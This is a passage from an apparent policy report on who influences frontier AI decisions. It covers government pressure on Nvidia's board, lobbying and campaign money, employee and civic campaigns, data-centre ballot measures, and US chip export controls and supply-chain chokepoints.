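In Nvidia's case, the government pressured the company. The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, amid questions about national security. On 17 November, its chairman said the directors did not intend to bring him back. Five days later, they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to a company filing described in International Business Times UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

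Much more is on the record here than for the executive order. The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns* quotes Trump saying "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do". Nvidia's board confirmed that it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government". An anonymous source said that Vice President JD Vance had acted as Trump's emissary over the weekend before the announcement. Semafor reported that Trump himself had dialled into a board meeting, but he told CNBC only that he "was represented".

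Trump likes to take credit for popular decisions, so his own account doesn't establish how much he influenced this one. Some employees and prominent figures in Silicon Valley also wanted Huang back. Nvidia's shares opened about a third higher after the announcement, so the directors could reasonably have thought shareholders agreed. The directors had also asked for national security assurances, which the government was best placed to give. In its statement, the board didn't separate those assurances from the president's wish for Huang to return, and Nvidia didn't disclose the advice it received.

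Still, the reversal took five days, and the directors were responsible for a company that needs the government's permission to sell its best chips abroad. No law lets a president choose Nvidia's chief executive. *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*, by Boyle, Green and Trentmann, quotes John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, as saying that the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". His colleague Jeffrey Gordon calls the pattern "Presidentialism" and thinks it is strongest where a chief executive is close to Trump.

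Trump and Vance hold office, so a reform that covered only unelected advisers would not apply to them. Congress may be able to find out more. Three House committees were already investigating Huang's case in November, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to use his party's full power to investigate any wrongdoing by the administration. Democrats will be able to subpoena Nvidia's records once they control both houses in January.

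### Studies of industry influence

Two well-reported cases can't show how often private access changes AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. The experts worried most about capture that led to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals.

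The researchers counted the interviews in which each channel of influence came up. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials work on, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten, control of information in nine, and officials' deference to people of high status in seven. The last fits what is known of the May calls quite well. These counts measure what experts notice, so they don't show that agenda-setting has changed more rules than advocacy has.

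Public consultations give researchers a larger sample. In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith analysed responses to consultations that preceded the EU AI Act. Every type of respondent, including business, supported regulation in some form. Businesses worried less about AI's harms and wanted laxer rules than other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The analysis does not show whether companies got the rules they asked for.

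In a 2006 study of American regulations outside AI, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 rules with the changes that agencies then made. Agencies seemed to move towards what businesses wanted, but not what other commenters wanted. This method misses anything companies told officials before an agency published its first draft.

Requests for official documents sometimes reveal those earlier conversations. In 2023, Time magazine obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, arguing that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2023 left out earlier wording that would have treated such systems as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for much the same thing, so the documents don't show whose argument worked.

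Spending figures are easier to find but harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying for 2025, and Meta about $26 million. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that digital companies declared €151 million a year in lobbying spending in Brussels, a third more than in 2023. These totals leave out political donations. Greg Brockman, a senior executive at OpenAI, and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations linked to him, the Wall Street Journal reported, about eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. A large donation doesn't guarantee the outcome a company wants, since Trump refused in May to sign the order that OpenAI had backed.

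### Why officials talk in private

Private conversations are fast. The appearance of Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring prompted days of round-the-clock calls at the White House. The model's ability to find software flaws was an immediate problem, and a public consultation would have taken weeks. Officials also need to learn from people who understand the technology. The Wall Street Journal describes White House aides who had to learn about AI as they went along and asked people in the industry how it worked.

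Some discussions about frontier AI should stay secret. Tillipman (2026) criticizes the government's classified benchmark in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, but she accepts that the tests themselves must be confidential, because developers would game any that officials published. Voters also elected the president, who is free to take advice from unelected people.

These are good reasons for officials to hear companies in private, but not for letting whoever calls last settle a matter that several departments have spent weeks negotiating. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein complain that the administration had no reliable process for resolving disagreements about frontier AI. In May, 17 days before the order against Anthropic, they also argued that those who cheered the cancellation would be disappointed, because officials would keep dealing with companies through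 back channels and improvise in a crisis.

### Criteria, registers and written reasons

Tillipman wants the government to publish a common method for evaluating models and accredit outside assessors to apply it. The NSA would add details in a classified annex. A company that wanted special treatment would then have to ask officials to depart from a standard that its rivals could read.

Contact registers record private lobbying of officials. Ireland requires lobbyists to report three times a year which officials they contacted, about what, and what result they wanted. The US Federal Communications Commission goes further in many of its proceedings, requiring anyone who makes an argument to its decision-makers in private to file a public summary, usually within two business days. Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, phoned the Commerce Secretary to ask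 for a shorter review. Under a similar rule, a rival or a safety group could read the argument that week and respond before the department decided.

A register of calls to the White House still wouldn't show whether a call changed anyone's mind, and it could miss callers who work through a sympathetic member of staff, as Semafor's sources say happened in May. It also wouldn't capture decisions that agencies make through their contracts. Tillipman expects agencies to favour bidders that have taken part in the voluntary review, and expects taking part to eventually become a condition of selling to the government. The government's security checks for cloud services began as guidance and became a requirement in much the same way. She thinks the people who derailed the signing would find it far harder to fight thousands of separate contract terms.

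Written reasons would be most useful when a decision has an identifiable target. Agencies already have to explain new regulations, and Congress could require the Commerce Department to explain any order that holds back a model, with a secret version for a judge if necessary. Making a president explain why he did not sign something would be much harder. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the main law on agency procedure doesn't apply to the president.

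Congress could also make such rules harder to change with a phone call by putting them in a statute. The 90-day period became 30 days over a weekend because an executive order needs only one signature. If a statute had set the period, Sacks and the companies would have needed majorities in both houses to shorten it. They could still have lobbied the legislators who wrote it, as OpenAI did in Brussels, but they would have had to persuade many more people, and some of their opponents would have had time to reply.

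## When have employees, campaigners and voters changed a decision?

Most employees, campaigners and voters can't speak to a president directly, so they have to rely on strength of numbers, scarce skills or an official who will act for them. Whether their pressure worked depends on what they demanded, what changed, and what would probably have happened without them. The last of these is always partly a guess, but the order of events can help narrow it down.

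### The revolt that brought Altman back

Within three days of Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within a week of the dismissal, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman and replace most of the board.

Investors also wanted Altman back, so he might have returned without the letter. But no investor had a vote on the non-profit's board, so the directors could have kept refusing them. The directors could not run the company without its staff, however, and Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave believable.

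The employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The revolt shows that staff can overturn a board's decision, but not that they will use this power to make a company more cautious. The employees helped remove directors whose legal duty was to the non-profit's mission.

### Why scarce skills give staff leverage

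Few people can train a frontier model, and rivals will hire those who can. Drawing on earlier work by Haydn Belfield, Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that this shortage and a shared culture give AI researchers and engineers unusual bargaining power. Her main precedent is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees demanded that the company withdraw, some resigned, and Google let the contract expire. Without the protest, it would probably have renewed the contract. But the Pentagon found other contractors to continue the work.

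Staff have had less success since then. Google and Amazon employees asked their companies to cancel a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Both companies kept it, and in 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices. Reis sees signs that workers now resist military contracts less.

OpenAI's employees affected a political donation in 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light federal regulation of AI, and planned to give another $25 million. He backed out after many employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. He would probably have made the second donation if they hadn't objected, since he had already planned it.

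Employees may not keep this leverage. METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that companies will come to depend less on any one researcher.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested that this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". His posts drew well over 100 million views.

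Four days later Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress and promised to admit outside evaluators. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

The essay followed months of similar calls from within the AI industry, so its timing alone doesn't show that Coxon prompted it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Anthropic had called in early June for slowing or suspending development, and that Altman had said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. The Hugging Face incident had given all of them a concrete reason for concern.

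Coxon may well have hastened the essay's publication and made the essay harder for rivals to ignore. He is much less likely to have caused Anthropic's change of position, and he didn't get the ban he suggested.

Politicians also reacted quickly. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats demanding new regulation that week. But two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, which would have alarmed politicians even without the resignation.

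### What limits employees

Coxon had unusually little to lose by leaving. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, and that Anthropic's employees must stay six before they own any of their promised shares. A colleague with several years of shares would have more reason to keep quiet, especially before a stock market listing. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His warning was about where the race was heading, so he could give it without revealing a secret.

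Companies have sometimes used employees' shares to keep them silent. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and they cover most of the information an outsider would need to check an employee's warning.

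Whistleblower law protects only some of the people who might speak up. California's SB 53, for example, covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

Suppose a researcher who trained Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, sees a test result that managers have ignored. If safety isn't part of her job, SB 53 probably doesn't protect her for reporting it. The law wouldn't protect even a safety researcher for posting the result online or giving it to METR. The OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs after talking to METR would have the same problem if they relied on SB 53. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report suspected lawbreaking,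 and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

Congress has not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers, though Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will enter the House in January, wants such protections in federal law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The campaign over OpenAI's conversion

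In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit that controlled the business would receive shares but give up control. Dozens of Californian charities, foundations and unions formed a coalition to oppose the plan. They argued that OpenAI had built its business with assets that the law reserved for charity, and many of them wanted the full value to go to independent charities. Another group, which included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked officials to keep the non-profit in control.

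None of these groups could block the plan. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, because American law leaves that to state attorneys general. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the campaigners sent legal arguments and evidence of public concern to the attorneys general of those two states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The attorneys general could go to court, and even a failed lawsuit could have delayed the conversion for months. That delay could have lost OpenAI billions of dollars, because SoftBank had the right to cut that much from a promised investment if the company had not restructured by the end of 2025.

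OpenAI gave way on control in May 2025, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general. They let the conversion go ahead in October on several conditions. Besides the foundation's powers over directors and releases, these included:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The head of the foundation's safety committee can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors.
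- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The campaigners who wanted the non-profit to stay in control largely got what they asked for, but those who wanted the assets moved to independent charities did not. The foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and remains tied to the company it oversees.

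The attorneys general would probably have reviewed the deal without the campaign. Jennings had begun asking questions before most of the letters arrived, and Elon Musk was already suing to stop the conversion. But a review could have raised the price of the non-profit's stake without changing the terms on control. The campaign probably mattered most on control, where its arguments gave the officials a public case for insisting on changes. OpenAI later subpoenaed several of its critics as part of the dispute with Musk, which was a serious expense for small charities.

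### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in some American towns can make local laws directly. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers' counts differ, and a consultancy cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) found 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

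WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80 percent of voters in Trenton backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. Frontier developers now want one-gigawatt sites, which use 40 times that much power. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

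Many of these limits would not exist if residents had left the decision to their councils. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). One opposition group estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

The effect on construction is much smaller so far. Projects in Ohio that already have permits will mostly go ahead, WVXU reports, and state law often protects approved projects elsewhere. More than 300 local bans across the country had delayed only three developments by early November, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Those three would use 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open by 2027. The bans may even help some owners of existing sites, which National Law Review expects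 to face less competition and charge higher rents.

State governments could do more. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American capacity. Unlike the 2.3 gigawatt figure, which measures what has already happened, this is a forecast about what newly elected officials may do.

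Most of these voters were complaining about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials, not trying to control frontier models. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) warns against treating the results as a national verdict, since about half of the successful measures were in Ohio and some only required extra approval. Companies can also build elsewhere. Cato notes that Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

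### Did AI change votes?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on the same day, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) also treat the result as a rejection of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. They point to winners in Texas and Ohio who campaigned against data centres.

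Hashim concluded that AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. A few days before the election, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had cited a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem. A Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) said the Iran war and its effects at home were among the top factors in the result, though he thought the party's ties to technology companies had also hurt it.

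The polls are easier to reconcile than the analysts' conclusions, since a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people connect with their electricity bills. Neither kind of question shows how someone would have voted if AI had not been an issue.

Democrats did well almost everywhere, so the winners' campaigns also don't show whether campaigning on AI won votes. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with those in similar districts who didn't. If both groups gained equally, the issue probably won few extra votes.

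Politicians may act on the issue even if it changed few votes. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

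Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, perhaps one requiring approval of the most powerful models. National Law Review is more doubtful because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, Trump can veto them, and Democrats disagree about licensing and liability. Its doubts seem better founded for a law that would let officials block models. Hearings are much more certain because a majority can hold them without the president's consent.

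### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) fought over AI regulation. The totals below come from a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit republished.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Main backers | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic and AI safety donors |
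| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Voters elected 85 percent of Leading the Future's candidates and 59 percent of Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe seats inflate a win rate. Candidates backed by Fairshake, a similar network for the cryptocurrency industry, won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

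The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores, who lost despite the larger sum spent on his side. Its campaign against him also brought new opponents into politics and led to the staff objections over Brockman's second gift.

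In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The group also spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida but endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written state AI laws in California and Colorado. Both had other advantages, so it is unclear whether they needed the group's money. Anthropic gave Public First $40 million this year, so the group's wins are partly wins for one frontier developer over its rivals.

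A group that loses elections can still help stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the group's allies need only 41 senators to block it. Public First needs to win over far more people to pass a law.

### Business users ask for a say

Businesses that buy AI have begun to organise separately from the companies that build it. America's AI Deployer Council is one of the newer groups to claim a say on their behalf. Wang thinks deployers' local knowledge should entitle them to make the final decision on how their systems act. These businesses have some of that knowledge, and developers have a reason to listen to them because they are paying customers.

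Their interests only partly match those of safety campaigners. A bank may want developers to disclose faults and pay for the damage their models cause, but it also wants steady access to the newest model and few legal duties of its own. If a government suspended Larch, the bank might lose a service it relied on through no fault of its own.

Colorado offers some evidence that businesses that use AI can influence legislation. In 2024 the state passed a law on AI used for decisions such as hiring and lending, with duties for both developers and the businesses that use their systems. Businesses pressed for changes, and in August 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. Technology companies had also lobbied for changes, and Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the law, so pressure from business users was only part of the reason for the delay. The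 delay affected rules for particular uses of AI, not the release of a frontier model.

### What pressure has not changed

Employees and outsiders have been most successful at changing decisions when the decision-maker needed something from them or their allies that it could not quickly replace. OpenAI needed its staff in 2023 and the cooperation of two attorneys general in 2025. A data centre needs land in a town whose residents may be able to vote on it. Coxon had only his own job to give up, and Anthropic could carry on without him.

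No campaign, vote or staff protest is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run, kept a finished model off the market or made a developer withdraw one. OpenAI itself chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and a government order took Fable offline. The campaign over OpenAI's structure helped secure a foundation committee that can halt a release, but the committee's members, rather than the campaigners, decide whether to use that power.

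Speed is one reason for this. OpenAI's conversion took ten months from announcement to completion, which gave its opponents time to organise and find officials who could act. But GPT-5.6 went from a restricted preview to general release in 13 days. Companies also usually keep training decisions secret until they have made them.

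## Does a concentrated supply chain strengthen governments or companies?

A supplier could stop a training run by declining to deliver the chips, whereas no civil society campaign has stopped one. Very few companies make what a frontier model needs, so anyone who can direct those companies has a say over who trains one. So far the US government has used this power mainly against foreign companies and hardly at all to make American developers more careful. Nvidia, the most important chip supplier, has had a good deal of influence over the rules.

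### Who could turn a newcomer away

Advanced chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet machines that cutting-edge chips require, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). Manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC use these machines to make chips that other companies design. TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of this contract manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next largest were Samsung with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover all types of chips, and TSMC's lead is larger for the most advanced ones.

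AI chips also need a lot of fast memory. Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron together earned 88 percent of third-quarter revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory. China's CXMT earned 9 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). AI chips use a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from the three larger companies. SK hynix sells the most, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026).

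The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. AMD, Google and Amazon design alternatives. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. In the wider cloud services market, Amazon has 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

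Suppose a start-up in São Paulo wants to train its own version of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, which took 6 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and developers often get around 40 percent of that in a long training run. The start-up would therefore need about 19,000 H100s for three months. The table shows how few companies would have to refuse before the start-up couldn't get the chips.

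| Layer | Refusals needed | Governments with jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | 1: ASML | The Netherlands; the US, through American parts |
| Advanced manufacturing | 2 or 3: TSMC, Samsung and perhaps Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, the US |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3: SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, the US |
| AI chips | 4: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | The US |
| Cloud | Dozens, although three companies have 61 percent of the market | Mostly the US |
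| Model developers | None, since a newcomer doesn't need their consent | Mostly the US and China |

The counts leave out Chinese suppliers. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, but it might still be able to equip one start-up that the Chinese government favoured.

ASML would be a poor choice for stopping this start-up, although it looks like the most powerful company in the table. It can't know which customer will end up with a chip from one of its machines, so a refusal to supply them would hurt the whole industry. The effect would also take time, because manufacturers could keep using the machines they already have. A cloud provider could turn the start-up away today, but another might accept it. Nvidia comes closest to being able to stop a particular customer quickly, because most of the smaller cloud providers depend on its chips.

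### How a state uses a chokepoint

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how governments exploit networks like this one. Much of the traffic in a global network passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and collect information from it, which they call the panopticon effect. In 2012, for example, the European Union made SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries payment messages between banks, disconnect many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its exports.

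American authority over chips extends beyond American territory. TSMC uses American design software and manufacturing equipment, and even ASML's machines contain American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States therefore claims the right to stop the sale of a chip made in Taiwan, even if no American company takes part. It can put a foreign company that disobeys on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from American technology. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the main suppliers comply because they need the American market, not because their own countries' laws require it.

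A government can have jurisdiction over a hub and still have little capacity to govern AI. Taiwan has the most important factories in the chain, but it is among the weakest of seven major economies in that capacity, according to García-Herrero and Dutta's *Programmable Sovereignty* (2026). They argue that only the United States and China can come close to controlling the whole chain, so every other country depends on one or both. China's chokepoint is in rare earths, metals required for many electronic products. In 2025 it began requiring licences for some foreign-made goods containing even traces of Chinese material.

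In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for using the chip supply chain to govern AI. They wrote that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. Regulators can detect it, because a large training run needs a large data centre. They can deny people access to it, because two developers can't use the same chip at once, whereas both can copy the same algorithm. They can measure it by counting chips and knowing how fast each one works. And they have only a few chipmakers to watch.

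A government could use these properties to find out who is training large models, direct chips towards some developers and away from others, or enforce rules. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong form of enforcement in which only companies that met safety requirements could do very large training runs. For Larch, this would move the government's decision from release, when officials acted in June, to the start of training, when outsiders now have the least influence.

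Compute is only a rough guide to danger, as disputes over thresholds in state laws have shown. Sastry and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power. The United States has barely tried using control over compute to make AI safer. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No American law makes the sale of chips to an American developer depend on how safely it trains its models.

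### Selling chips to China

Chip exports are a better test of whether concentration strengthens governments, because the United States has restricted them since 2022. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 at calculations but has more memory.

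The rule that followed in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), ended the presumption that officials would refuse such sales. The bureau, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, would now consider each application separately. A seller had to certify that exports would not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. China could receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers did.

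In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. Between December and May, companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,000, or about 26 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If each approved chip were as fast as an H100, they could train about 45 models like Larch at once.

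But the records list the approved orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Nvidia has since said it stopped sending H200s to China. Its lobbying changed the policy but had not led to any of these sales by May.

The approvals also raise doubts about how carefully the government used its power. Officials let Tencent buy 150,000 chips even though the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD also received approvals, but the Pentagon did not formally list them until June 2026, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

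The Megaspeed case concerns enforcement. The research group C4ADS linked Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether the company was smuggling chips to China. Then Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. This sequence doesn't prove that Nvidia ended the department's investigation. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had counted every chip it supplied.

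On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. The department had the legal power to list the company much earlier, so the delay suggests that officials lacked evidence, agreement or willingness to act.

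### The rule on rented computing

Chinese companies could also rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. American rules restricted exports to China but did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as a result.

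On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict remote access to advanced chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement also applies to data centres that already have the chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence.

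The limit equals the power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed for the São Paulo start-up, 750 chips would take more than six years to train Larch. A Chinese developer could try to split the training run among 26 data centres, each just under the limit, but the rule counts data centres as one if they share a workload.

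The rule also affects the start-up, even though the company isn't Chinese. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four other countries, because American officials think the chips might be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American start-up could therefore build a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one could.

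The department may not have the legal power to do all of this. It previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it asked Congress for a law to change that, which has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the announcement described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

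Companies complied before any court could consider the question. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Nvidia's sellers went further than the rule required and cut off cloud providers that rented any capacity to Chinese customers, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*.

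Congress may make these limits harder for a president to relax. House leaders from both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently stop Chinese buyers from getting the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If it passed, Huang would have to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas in 2025 he needed to persuade only the administration.

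The export record shows that the US government can quickly change what foreign companies can buy. Nvidia's influence was greatest when officials had discretion, as they did over the H200. Once the administration decided to close the rental route, Nvidia helped carry out a rule that lost it customers.

### Suppliers as investors and enforcers

Suppliers have gained a different kind of power by investing in the developers that buy from them. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, for example, and Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to do so. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

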